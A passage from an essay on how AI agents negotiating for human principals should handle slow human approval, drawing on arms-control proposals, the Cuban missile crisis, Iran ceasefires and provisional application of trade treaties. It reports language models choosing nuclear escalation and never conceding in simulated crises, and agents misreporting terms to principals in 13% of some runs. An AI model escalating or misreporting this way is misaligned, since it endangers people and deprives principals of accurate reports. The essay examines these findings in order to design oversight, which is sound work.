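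The amount of progress in a tenfold increase in time horizon depends on the starting point, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Above half an hour, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time, so the next tenfold increase should represent substantial progress.

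Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss this kind of drift in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute argues that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Their proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training any model with more than 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same number of calculations. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time the agreement takes effect, models trained at the limit will be more capable, potentially much more, than models trained with as many calculations today. The limit could therefore be less strict in practice than it seemed at signing.

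They would let the parties change the limits during negotiations or after the agreement takes effect. They also want changes to require as few parties as possible, with the United States and China as the first members of a council that governs the agreement. That would help with slow replies too, provided the council's members don't need approval from home each time.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. On that estimate, if the United States paused when it signed an agreement and took a year to ratify it while Chinese developers carried on, it would lose its lead halfway through the year. Its negotiators would know this beforehand, so it's hard to imagine them agreeing to stop first.

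Both sides would also have a reason to rush. The proposal keeps today's AI available, so a developer that finished a very large model just before the start date might keep something its rivals could no longer build. The rush would have some limits. Unlike a fishery, which can draw boats from elsewhere, a developer can't double its stock of chips in a few months, though it can move chips from serving customers to training. Large training runs also take weeks or months, so a developer would barely have time to plan and complete a new one if approval took only a few weeks, but it could complete several if approval took a year.

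An AI agreement could apply its limit to every model trained after the day of signing, much as the fishing agreement could count fish caught after that day. Any oversized model trained during the rush would become illegal when the agreement took effect, but, as with nuclear tests, the developers would keep what they had learned from training it.

Detection would be slow at first. Under the proposal, nobody could keep more than 16 high-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities, and inspectors would have continuing access to the chips inside. Once this system was running, a large illegal training run would probably be detected fairly soon. But governments would first have to find the existing chips, using inspections, power consumption data and intelligence work. Until they did, each side would have to rely largely on the other's word, during the months when both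 were most tempted to rush.

Arms control treaties run on much slower timetables than AI would need. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, as perhaps the closest precedent. That treaty had a 15-year term and let either side withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Six months is a τ of only about 0.03 over 15 years, and neither country could transform its arsenal in that time. At the current pace, AI time horizons triple in six months.

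The 1991 treaty also took more than three years to enter into force, partly because the Soviet Union broke up after signing it and the successor states had to work out who would take on its obligations. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow more than 2,000-fold in that time. A trend extrapolated that far is unreliable, but even a tenth of that growth would leave an agreement regulating models that no longer mattered.

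Scher and colleagues also describe a staged version of their agreement, which builds gradually from current conditions to the full set of restrictions. Stages help when approval is slow, because governments could approve an easy first step, such as locating chips, before agreeing on the ban. But a stage that announced the ban's start date before anyone had counted the chips would give developers notice to rush and leave inspectors unable to see them doing it.

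## Crises in which a slow answer can mean escalation

Suppose the fishing dispute turns into a standoff, with patrol ships from the two countries facing each other across a disputed line. At midnight, the countries' AI agents agree that both sides will pull back ten miles, but one country's defence minister can't approve the withdrawal until six in the morning.

Two ships may collide during those six hours, and then neither government could accept terms it would have welcomed at midnight. The other country may take the silence for a refusal and send more ships. The captains don't know about the deal, so they will keep following their standing orders, which may require them to fire if another ship comes too close. If the chance of a serious incident is 1% every hour, the risk is about 6% over a six-hour wait and about 50% over three days of cabinet discussion.

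But if the minister's first impulse is to attack, six hours of delay may prevent a war.

### Letters in October 1962

Both effects appear in the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and for the next six days he and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, bargained mostly by letter.

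Kennedy and Khrushchev mainly traded accusations in their first letters. Khrushchev's letter of 23 October, in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1962), accused the United States of violating the United Nations Charter and the freedom of the seas. Kennedy, in his *Draft of President Kennedy's Letter to Chairman Khrushchev, October 23, 1962*, blamed the Soviet government for secretly supplying the missiles. He also asked Khrushchev to keep Soviet ships from challenging the blockade, so that events would not make the situation harder to control. A faster channel probably wouldn't have settled anything.

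Speed mattered more once Khrushchev had made an offer. On Friday 26 October, he hinted that he would withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. A messenger delivered his letter, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 pm, which was 9:43 am in Washington. The embassy translated and cabled it, and it reached the White House at 9:15 pm, eleven and a half hours after delivery.

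By the time Kennedy answered on Saturday evening, Khrushchev had changed the offer. In a second letter, broadcast by Radio Moscow that morning, he also wanted American missiles out of Turkey. Kennedy's advisers weren't sure which offer still stood. Kennedy replied to the first letter. The *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26, 1962* required work on the missile bases to stop first. He also sent the text to the Soviet embassy in Washington and released it to the press. Meanwhile his brother Robert, the attorney general, privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would go too. Robert also said that Washington needed an answer the next day, so silence beyond Sunday would have looked like a refusal.

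Khrushchev accepted by radio. TASS, the Soviet news agency, put out an English text of his *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*, so the Americans did not have to translate it. Kennedy answered that afternoon. He explained in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962) that he was replying to the broadcast because the official text had not yet reached him.

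| Message | Route | Time in Washington | Time since the message it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev's offer | Messenger, then embassy cable | Friday, 9:43 am | |
| Kennedy's reply | Cable, Soviet embassy and press | Saturday, 8:05 pm | 34 hours |
| Khrushchev's acceptance | Radio and TASS | Sunday, about 9 am | 14 hours (the clocks went back overnight) |
| Kennedy's answer | Press, then cable | Sunday, 4:35 pm | 7.5 hours |

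Getting the letter to the White House took only about a third of the first 34 hours. Kennedy and his advisers spent the other 23 hours deciding what to say. Radio couldn't speed up that decision. It also couldn't carry secrets, so the promise about Turkey had to go through the ambassador.

In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, the "hotline", which opened that August. It was a teleprinter line rather than a telephone, with a radio circuit as a backup, and each side wrote in its own language. Writing reduces the risk of mishearing and lets a leader think before answering. Over such a line, Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October would probably have printed in Washington within about an hour, but it would still have needed translating, and the hotline wouldn't have shortened the 23 hours of deliberation.

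### Officers who acted during the wait

While the leaders were considering each other's terms on 27 October, their forces came close to starting a war. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) describes three incidents from that day. Soviet and Cuban troops shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, killing the pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace before returning to Alaska, and Khrushchev pointed out to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken it for a nuclear bomber. Hours after Anderson's death, the US Navy used small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

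Neither leader had ordered any of this. Soviet officers in Cuba gave the order to fire on Anderson's plane without waiting for Moscow, and the submarine was out of contact, so a faster deal between the two leaders would not have protected its crew unless someone could tell them about it. Similarly, even if the agents settle the patrol ships' withdrawal in seconds and the minister approves it immediately, the danger lasts until the last captain receives the order.

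Delay on the American side helped that afternoon. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier in the week that if a Soviet battery shot down an American plane, the air force would destroy the battery. When one did, Kennedy postponed the strike. A quick automatic reply can deter cheating in a fishing race, but here it would have killed Soviet soldiers while Khrushchev was deciding whether to back down.

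### Six days to think

The Americans had also taken their time in the week before Kennedy announced the blockade. He learned of the missiles on 16 October, and that day he and his advisers mostly discussed air strikes. Over the next few days they moved towards a blockade, which they could tighten or lift later while keeping an air strike available. On 21 October the general who would have commanded the strikes told Kennedy that he couldn't promise to destroy every missile. Nobody in Washington knew that Soviet forces in Cuba had nuclear weapons for use against an invasion.

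Robert Kennedy (1969) argued in *Thirteen Days*, his memoir of the Cuban missile crisis, that if the group advising the president had had to decide within 24 hours, it would have chosen a much riskier course. He had reason to tell the story this way, and recordings of the early meetings show him taking a harder line than the memoir suggests. But the recordings confirm that the group first favored air strikes and later settled on a blockade.

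This delay did unusually little harm. The Soviet government didn't know that the Americans had found the missiles, so no offer was waiting for an answer and nobody in Moscow was trying to interpret the silence. The delay still did some harm, because construction crews kept working on the missile sites all week.

According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the recorded meetings of Kennedy's committee come to 43 hours and about 260,000 words. In that study, three language models produced three times as many words while playing a simulated nuclear crisis. AI agents could presumably get through a week of argument in minutes. But some of what steered the committee away from air strikes, such as the general's estimate, came from outside the committee, and faster reasoning wouldn't have made it arrive sooner.

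### Language models in simulated crises

Payne, of King's College London, ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with each model leading a nuclear-armed power. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a chosen action with a harsher one, and only the player whose action had changed knew it was an accident.

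The table gives the share of games in which each model reached three levels of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened when accidents escalated actions that were already extreme. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in one game. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

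GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline and always used them in games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the difference. The deadlines also limited the number of turns, not the time a model had to think. The results therefore don't show that quick decisions cause escalation, but they suggest an offer that expires quickly could be dangerous in a crisis if the losing side sees it as the last chance to win.

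No model made a concession in any of the 21 games, even when losing, although eight of the 30 options were concessions. The mildest action any model chose was returning to the starting line, which made up 6.9% of choices. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar result from an earlier study, in which five models ran simulated countries. All five escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

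The game format may have encouraged aggression. Each of Payne's games produced a winner, and conceding spared no real voters or soldiers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models a single decision after nine fixed rounds of escalation, and presented the choice as a move in an academic game so that all nine would take part. Models may behave differently when they believe the consequences are real. However, Payne mentions a 2024 comparison in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in the same kind of exercise, so the game format probably doesn't explain all of the aggression. Newer models may also behave differently from the three that Payne tested.

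Even so, it would be reckless to let models like these choose a country's response in a crisis. The results also count against the more modest idea of letting an agent de-escalate without approval, since Payne's models had that freedom and never used it to concede anything. A government that wants quick de-escalation would do better to choose the steps itself beforehand. For example, the minister could approve a ten-mile withdrawal and leave the agent to settle only the time and coordinates with the other side.

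### Ceasefires with Iran

Ceasefires can take effect quickly when only a few leaders need to approve them. On the evening of 23 June 2025, President Trump announced that Israel and Iran would end their twelve-day war the next day. Both sides broke the truce in its first hours, but it then held for eight months, until the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026.

The first truce in the 2026 war came almost as quickly. Iran rejected a Pakistani draft for a 45-day ceasefire on 5 April. Two days later, just before Trump's deadline for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, the United States and Iran agreed to stop fighting for two weeks. They hadn't settled whether the truce covered Lebanon, where Israel was fighting Iran-backed Hezbollah. Pakistan's prime minister announced it did, but Israel's prime minister said it didn't. Within hours Israel launched its heaviest wave of strikes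 on Lebanon since the war began, and Iranian media reported that Iran had stopped shipping through the strait in response.

A fuller agreement took about two more months. *Mediators worked through threats and strikes to broker the US-Iran deal* (Ahmed, Sewell and colleagues, 2026) describes tough diplomacy that outbreaks of violence repeatedly threatened. Pakistan's prime minister announced on Friday 12 June that the final text was ready (The Jerusalem Post, *US-Iran ceasefire deal reached, says Pakistain's Sharif*). The two sides planned to sign a week later (Reuters, *US and Iran reach peace deal with signing set for Friday*, 2026) but moved faster. By 16 June they had signed a preliminary memorandum electronically (Pakistan Today, *US-Iran preliminary ceasefire deal signed*, 2026), and the two presidents signed on 17 June.

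The consent of Iran's supreme leader also mattered. He said on 18 June that he had approved the deal despite reservations, according to The Straits Times' *Iran’s supreme leader says he approved deal as US lifts ports blockade* (2026). The US Congress had no such role before the signing. The White House sent it the text a day later, according to The News International's *Text of interim US-Iran agreement sent to Congress* (2026).

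Approval therefore took about five days, and the delay did little visible harm. Israel attacked Lebanon again during that time, but the parties still announced the deal, according to Geo News' *Pakistan-mediated breakthrough* (2026). They could wait partly because the April truce was still in place, though both sides had broken it many times.

The memorandum broke down anyway, three weeks after the presidents had signed it. Geo News' *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026) blames much of this on vague wording. One article required Iran to use its "best efforts" to let commercial ships through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas before the war. Iran took this as recognition of its right to manage the strait, while the United States took it to mean that Iran should help ships through and not restrict them by force.

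Iran fired on ships that used a route it hadn't approved, and on 7 July the United States revoked Iran's licence to sell oil. Trump declared the deal over the next day, and American forces hit 90 targets that night, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). By November the two governments were quietly negotiating again (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026).

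AI agents might have shortened the two months of bargaining, and could easily have pointed out that the article had two readings. But both governments may have signed only because each could keep its own reading. If so, clearer wording might have prevented a deal.

### Whether a pause is easier to undo than an attack

Governments could let agents start de-escalating immediately but require human approval for attacks, because a withdrawal is easier to reverse. A minister who wakes up to find that patrol ships have pulled back ten miles can send them forward again, but can't undo a missile strike.

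The June memorandum broadly fits this pattern. The United States quickly lifted its blockade of Iranian ports and allowed oil sales, and Iran was supposed to reopen the strait at once. These steps were easy to reverse, and within a month the United States had revoked the oil licence and Iran had declared the strait closed again. Releasing Iran's frozen money would have been harder to undo, and on 30 June Qatar said it still hadn't transferred the $6 billion held in accounts there.

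The rule should depend on how easily a step can be undone, though, because an escalating step can be easier to reverse than a de-escalating one. Kennedy's blockade was an escalation, but he could lift it with a single order. A country that de-escalates by dismantling its missiles, freeing its prisoners or giving up a hilltop may not get them back.

The main objection to a pause is that the other side can use it to rearm. Hossein Shariatmadari, an Iranian newspaper editor, argued in April 2026 that the United States would use any ceasefire to prepare its next attacks. After the 2025 truce, every side had eight months to rebuild its stocks before the fighting started again.

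Suppose a country suffers 100 casualties a day and its government needs five days to approve a truce. If its agent starts the truce immediately and the government later approves, the country avoids 500 casualties. If the government refuses, the truce has only postponed the fighting and given the enemy five days to resupply. If each day of the pause leads to 50 extra casualties later, after allowing for the country's own resupply, starting immediately is better when the chance of approval is above one-third. If each day leads to 300 extra casualties, the chance has to be above three-quarters.

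The length of the wait does not affect these thresholds, because a longer pause increases the possible gain and the possible loss in the same proportion. In reality, the risk probably grows faster than the pause, since an army can move some ammunition in five days but can build new missiles in eight months. That is a reason to limit a truce that starts without approval to a few days. The calculation also leaves out the enemy's casualties and the chance that the war spreads, which both make stopping early more attractive.

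A truce can also restrict what each side does while it lasts. Kennedy insisted that work on the missile bases stop, and spy planes could check whether it had. After accepting Khrushchev's terms, he kept the blockade in place until 20 November, by which time Khrushchev had also agreed to remove his bombers from Cuba.

One-sided restraint can invite further aggression. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and then acted on it. Its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, and it won none of those games. The patrol ships should therefore withdraw in small matching steps, with each side moving another mile only after the other has moved.

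As with the catch limit, an automatic reply to a breach should be small. If any breach had ended the 2025 truce, the truce would have collapsed on its first morning. The agent could halt its own side's withdrawal within minutes, without firing on anyone, and let the minister decide whether to end the truce.

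## Provisional application: carrying out an agreement before it is approved

If the patrol ships start pulling back before the minister has approved the withdrawal, the two countries are applying their agreement provisionally. Governments often do this with treaties, especially trade treaties. Doing so avoids most of the loss from waiting, because tariffs fall or ships withdraw on the day the negotiators choose. The principal still decides later whether to approve the agreement, but what they would lose by rejecting it depends largely on terms the negotiators wrote beforehand.

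### What Article 25 allows

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states may apply a treaty, or part of one, before it enters into force if the treaty provides for this or they agree to it in some other way. Unless they have agreed on a different rule, a state can stop applying the treaty provisionally by telling the others that it doesn't intend to become a party. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties, with commentaries thereto* (2021) explains the rules in more detail. It isn't binding, but it mostly describes existing law.

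Every state involved has to agree to the early start. They can put their agreement in the treaty itself, a separate treaty or an exchange of notes, or adopt it as a decision at a conference. One state can also offer to apply a treaty that has no clause on the subject, but the others must then accept expressly, and the Commission says not objecting isn't enough. Practice can be looser. When Syria declared in 2013 that it would provisionally apply the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has no such clause, the other parties simply didn't object.

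From the agreed start date, the treaty binds the states that provisionally apply it. They must perform it in good faith, and they are responsible for breaches. These duties go much further than the Article 18 standstill, which only forbids a state to defeat a treaty's purpose. A state can end provisional application more easily than it can leave a treaty in force, because the procedures for ending a ratified treaty don't generally apply.

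Domestic law determines whether a government may agree to an early start. At the conference that adopted the convention, Guatemala, Costa Rica, Cameroon and Uruguay said their constitutions prevented them from supporting Article 25, according to the United Nations Secretariat's *Procedural History of Article 25 of the Vienna Convention* (2013). Once a government has agreed, however, it can't use its own law as an excuse for not performing. It can claim that its consent was invalid because it broke its own law only if the law it broke was a fundamental rule about its power to agree, and the breach would have been obvious to any other state acting in good faith.

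States can protect themselves by writing domestic limits into the agreement. The European Free Trade Association's trade agreements, for example, often allow provisional application only where a state's constitution permits it.

Provisional application usually ends when the treaty enters into force. Otherwise a state ends it by giving notice. Article 25 sets no notice period and the Commission chose not to add one, so the arrangement can stop as soon as the notice arrives unless the parties agree on a longer period. For example, the European Union's trade agreement with South Korea let either side stop from the first day of the month after notice. A state can also stop applying the treaty while still planning to join it, or stop only towards a state that has seriously broken its terms.

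Ending provisional application doesn't affect the rights and obligations that arose during it, unless the parties agree otherwise. For instance, an importer who paid a reduced tariff in that period wouldn't owe the difference.

A state's right to end provisional application by itself was almost left out of the convention. The Commission's 1962 draft let provisional application end only when the treaty entered into force or all the states concerned agreed to stop. The Netherlands objected that a government whose parliament had rejected a treaty should be able to stop by itself. Belgium made a similar point, and the conference added the right in 1968. It didn't accept Poland's proposal for six months' notice, or suggestions from Ceylon and India to limit how long provisional application could last.

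Humphrey Waldock, the British lawyer who prepared the Commission's drafts in the 1960s, had noticed that some treaties remained provisional until they ended because nobody expected a parliament to approve them in time. He told the conference that states typically began carrying out a treaty before approval when the matter was urgent, or when the treaty was plainly desirable and parliament was almost certain to approve it.

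### How the EU–Mercosur agreement became two

The trade agreement between the European Union and the South American bloc Mercosur doesn't fit Waldock's second situation. The Mercosur members taking part are Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay. Negotiations began in 2000, and for most of the next 25 years everyone expected a single agreement that the European Parliament and every EU member state would have to approve. Any national parliament could have stopped it.

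In September 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, presented it as two texts. The Partnership Agreement covers political cooperation as well as trade. The Interim Trade Agreement contains essentially the same trade obligations and nothing else, and it lapses once the Partnership Agreement enters into force. The European Parliament's *Resolution seeking an opinion from the Court of Justice* (2026) sets out what each one needs:

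| | Partnership Agreement | Interim Trade Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| EU governments, voting in the Council | Unanimity | Qualified majority |
| European Parliament | Consent | Consent |
| National ratification | All 27 member states | None |

The split is possible because the EU alone has authority over trade policy, while the wider agreement also covers matters on which the EU shares authority with its members. The split meant that the trade terms could take effect without ratification by the 27 member states.

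The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) explained that provisional application would come after both the Council and the European Parliament had agreed. Provisional application was meant only to let the EU begin with whichever Mercosur countries were ready. But on 9 January 2026 the Council authorised it together with the signing, before Parliament had voted on either text.

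The two sides signed on 17 January. Four days later Parliament voted by 334 to 324, with 11 abstentions, to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the agreements were compatible with the EU treaties. This froze ratification, because the Council can't conclude the agreements without Parliament's consent and Parliament is waiting for the Court's answer.

The European Commission announced on 26 February that it would provisionally apply the EU-Mercosur trade agreement, once Uruguay and Argentina had ratified (Agence Europe's *European Commission announces provisional application of EU-Mercosur agreement*). France called this a "bad surprise", according to The Rio Times' *Mercosur EU Trade Deal Moves to Provisional Application*. The agreement has applied between the EU and all four Mercosur countries since 1 May. Each Mercosur country had to ratify before taking part (LaPresse's *Mercosur trade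 agreement to be provisionally applied from 1 May* (2026)), so the South American side approved the deal before it began, while the European Parliament still hasn't approved it.

### The case for and against starting

The European Parliament's main complaint is about procedure, as it fears that the split changed the voting rules in the Council and denied national parliaments a say. *The Haunted EU-Mercosur Agreement* (Dimitrakos, 2026) makes the point more strongly, arguing that the Council's 1999 negotiating mandate, reaffirmed in 2018, had assumed a single agreement that every member state would ratify, and that the split seems to have damaged public trust. Dimitrakos also doubts that entry into force is "pending", the word Article 25 uses, when it depends on both a favourable opinion and a favourable vote.

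Parliament also objects to the agreement's content, partly because an arbitration panel could judge how the EU applies its precautionary principle, which lets it restrict a product before scientists have established whether it is harmful. Many European farmers fear cheaper imports produced under looser rules.

The Commission calls the legal doubts unjustified and cites a 2017 opinion of the same Court on a trade agreement with Singapore in support of the split. It also expects the agreement to save European exporters more than €4 billion a year in duties once the cuts are complete. MercoPress' *EU-Mercosur deal, six months on* (2026) reports that the EU can step in if agricultural prices fall by more than 5%, and that it has a €45 billion reserve for farmers. An economist at BBVA Research quoted in the article still expects some sectors to lose, including extensive beef farming in Europe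 and manufacturing in Mercosur.

In May, Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the Council's decision and to suspend provisional application until it ruled. The Court's vice-president refused the suspension on 29 September because Poland hadn't shown that serious and irreparable damage was likely before the final judgment (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland's application*, 2026). Imports from Mercosur were already entering the EU under similar food safety rules, and Poland had given no specific figures showing that farmers would go out of business. The vice-president didn't address whether the Council had acted lawfully, and the annulment case is still open.

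Starting early therefore shifted the burden from the agreement's supporters to its opponents. Until 1 May, supporters needed a majority in Parliament, which they may not have had. Opponents must now show irreparable harm to stop the agreement, and very few trade agreements cause such harm within two years.

### What a refusal would now require

Estimates of when the Court will answer have moved later. In April Dimitrakos thought it might take at least a year. In June Jornal de Brasília's *Acordo Mercosul-UE só deve ter chancela de tribunal europeu* (2026) reported that clearance was likely only at the end of 2027, and by November MercoPress was reporting that the opinion could take until early 2028. If it takes that long, Parliament would vote almost two years after the agreement began to apply.

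If Parliament rejects the agreements, the Council can't conclude them, but the lower tariffs don't end automatically. Dimitrakos explains that the Council would have to repeal its own decisions on signing and provisional application, and tell the Mercosur countries that the EU won't become a party. An unfavourable opinion from the Court would formally bar only entry into force, though Dimitrakos finds it hard to see how provisional application could continue after one.

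It isn't clear how much notice the EU would have to give to end provisional application. The agreement's *General and Final Provisions* have no separate rule for this, but they do let either side leave the agreement on nine months' notice. While the agreement applies provisionally, "the Parties" means the states applying it, so a lawyer could argue that the nine months apply then too. If they don't, Article 25 requires no notice period.

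The exit cost might still be moderate, because the tariff cuts are gradual. The Commission estimated that the EU would give up €330 million a year in import duties at the start and €1 billion a year after 15 years. If that amount rises steadily, it would be a little over €400 million a year by early 2028, so most of the increase would still be to come. A deal that made every cut on the first day would be much harder to refuse.

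### Forty-seven years of provisional tariffs

Provisional application can also last so long that the question of approval goes away. In October 1947, 23 countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which included some 45,000 tariff concessions. They wanted the concessions to take effect before traders and lobbyists could react. Eight of them, including the United States and Britain, began applying the agreement on 1 January 1948 under a separate protocol, expecting an International Trade Organization to take over the agreement soon.

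The US Congress never approved the International Trade Organization, and President Truman gave up on it in 1950. The tariff agreement, GATT, continued without it. Congress never voted to approve GATT either, and several American trade laws of the 1950s stated that they implied neither approval nor disapproval of it. GATT grew to 128 members and stayed provisional until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

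Two features made this tolerable. Countries applied the tariff rules in full, but most of the other rules only as far as their existing laws allowed, so a government didn't have to ask its legislature to change anything. Any government could also leave on 60 days' notice, and four did so between 1950 and 1953.

GATT was a success by most measures. Average tariffs in the main trading countries fell from roughly 22% to about 5%. It is less reassuring for anyone who cares about ratification, because governments that already had the benefits had little reason to risk a vote. Congress kept some control because presidents needed it to renew their authority to negotiate further tariff cuts, but it used that control on new deals and not on the original agreement.

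### Canada, and the parliaments that said no

The EU's trade agreement with Canada, signed in October 2016, has applied provisionally since 21 September 2017. The European Parliament had approved it by 408 votes to 254, but national parliaments had not, so the EU left out the parts that were most contentious and least clearly within its own powers, chiefly investor protection and the special court where investors could sue governments.

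Germany's constitutional court refused to block the signing in 2016. One of its conditions was that the German government could end provisional application by itself if necessary. The Council also declared that provisional application would end if ratification failed "permanently and definitively" in a member state and its government formally notified the EU.

By 2024, ten of the 27 member states still hadn't ratified the agreement. Cyprus's parliament voted against it in July 2020, and the French Senate did so in March 2024 by 211 to 44. Neither government sent the notification that would end it, and it continues to apply. A parliament's refusal has so far had no effect on the trade rules because the government, which wanted the agreement, decides whether to send that notification.

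The votes still mattered. The investor court, the part most opponents disliked, was left out of provisional application and can't start work until every member state ratifies the agreement, so national parliaments had a real decision to make about it.

### A treaty Russia never ratified

The most expensive case of provisional application so far involves the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investments in energy. Russia signed it in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. Article 45 required signatories to apply the treaty provisionally to the extent that doing so was "not inconsistent" with their constitution, laws or regulations.

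From 2003, the Russian authorities imposed enormous tax bills on the oil company Yukos, auctioned its main production business and forced it into bankruptcy. Companies that had held most of Yukos's shares began arbitration in 2005. Russia replied that it had never become a party, and that Russian law didn't allow arbitration of such a dispute without ratification.

In July 2014 the arbitrators ruled that Russia had unlawfully expropriated the shareholders. They assessed damages at about $66.7 billion, then reduced them by a quarter because of the shareholders' own conduct, to just over $50 billion.

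The arbitrators had sat in The Hague, so Russia challenged the awards in Dutch courts, where the outcome turned largely on the words "not inconsistent":

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | The Hague District Court | Set the awards aside, because the arbitration clause conflicted with Russian law |
| February 2020 | The Hague Court of Appeal | Restored them, because Russian law didn't rule out applying such a clause provisionally |
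| November 2021 | Supreme Court | Accepted that reading but sent back a claim that the shareholders had committed fraud |
| February 2024 | Amsterdam Court of Appeal | Rejected the fraud claim |
| October 2025 | Supreme Court | Dismissed Russia's last appeal |

By then, interest had brought the awards to more than $65 billion. Russia has refused to pay, and the shareholders have been trying to seize its assets in several countries.

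Russia gave notice in August 2009 that it was using its right to leave, and provisional application ended 60 days later. But the treaty protects investments made before that date for another 20 years, until October 2029, so leaving didn't help Russia with Yukos or any other investment already in place.

Russia owes the award for what it did to Yukos, and a government that had left the company alone could have withdrawn from the treaty without paying anything. Protecting investments long after a country withdraws also makes sense, because an investor can't move an oil field when a government changes its policy. Still, the Russian parliament never approved the treaty, and nothing it could have done in 2009 would have freed the country from its obligations toward existing investments.

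### Terms that affect the freedom to refuse

The four agreements made quite different choices.

| Agreement | What applied early | Who can stop it, and how fast | Vote before the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATT | Tariff rules in full, most others as far as existing law allowed | Any government, 60 days | None in the US Congress |
| Energy Charter Treaty (Russia) | Everything not inconsistent with domestic law | Any signatory, 60 days, but existing investments keep protection for 20 years | None in the Russian parliament |
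| EU–Canada | Mostly trade, without the investor court | Either side, one to two months | European Parliament yes, most national parliaments no |
| EU–Mercosur | The whole trade agreement | Either side, notice period unclear | Mercosur countries yes, European Parliament no |

Several of these choices would also work for agreements that AI agents negotiate. Agents could start the parts that are easy to reverse and leave the rest until the principal approves it, as the EU did with Canada. In the kitchen example, the firm could reserve the week and draw up plans immediately, but order the units and remove the sink only after the homeowner has read the contract.

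An agreement should list the parts that can be carried out before approval. The Yukos dispute shows how hard it can be for outsiders, and even judges, to determine what a general phrase such as "to the extent our rules allow" permits, though such a phrase looks safer for the principal. An AI agent on the other side can't check a company's internal policies, so the company could publish a short statement of what its own agent may start without approval. That would make it obvious when the agent had exceeded its authority. Similarly, under treaty law, a state that broke its own rules in consenting to a treaty can't use the breach to invalidate its consent unless the breach was obvious.

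The person entitled to refuse an agreement should also be able to stop it from being applied provisionally. In Cyprus and France, legislators voted no, but governments left the agreement running. The equivalent mistake with an AI agent would be to make the principal's refusal pass through the agent that negotiated the deal. In the PRESENT experiments described earlier, agents misreported terms or left out an important alternative in 13% of runs. A refusal should therefore go directly from the principal to the other side, or to the platform, and take effect without any action by the agent.

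The length of the notice period can matter more than the speed of review. Suppose two agents agree on a five-year supply of copper cable that costs the buyer $3,000 a month more than it should, and deliveries begin at once. If a human rejects the agreement after T months and ending it takes N months' notice, the buyer loses $3,000 × (T + N).

| Approval lag | No notice | Two months' notice | Nine months' notice |
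|---|---|---|---|
| One day | $100 | $6,100 | $27,100 |
| One month | $3,000 | $9,000 | $30,000 |
| One quarter | $9,000 | $15,000 | $36,000 |

These losses are all much smaller than the $180,000 the buyer would lose over the full five years. But with nine months' notice, a manager who reads the contract on the first day instead of after a month reduces the loss by less than a tenth.

The seller needs some notice before the buyer leaves, since it may have bought metal in advance. A buyer who can leave at any time for any reason also holds the free option described for the copper merchant, and would leave whenever the price fell. A reasonable compromise is to let the price follow the market and make the notice period as long as the seller needs to find another customer, which for copper might be days.

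The agents should also agree on which obligations remain if a principal refuses the deal. The buyer should still pay for goods already delivered, but other obligations should not continue for another twenty years, at least when a principal has never read the deal. If the seller has to build something specific to the buyer, the agents could agree on a maximum cancellation payment, so that before deciding, the principal knows the most that refusing could cost.

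A vote before the start is harder to copy, because the reason for starting early is that the principal isn't available. A partial substitute might be to start with only the parties that have approved. The Mercosur agreement could begin this way between the EU and whichever South American countries had ratified. Similarly, if the agents of ten companies agreed on a shared delivery service, the four companies whose managers had already approved could start it. This wouldn't work for a catch limit, because the countries that hadn't approved would catch the fish that the others left.

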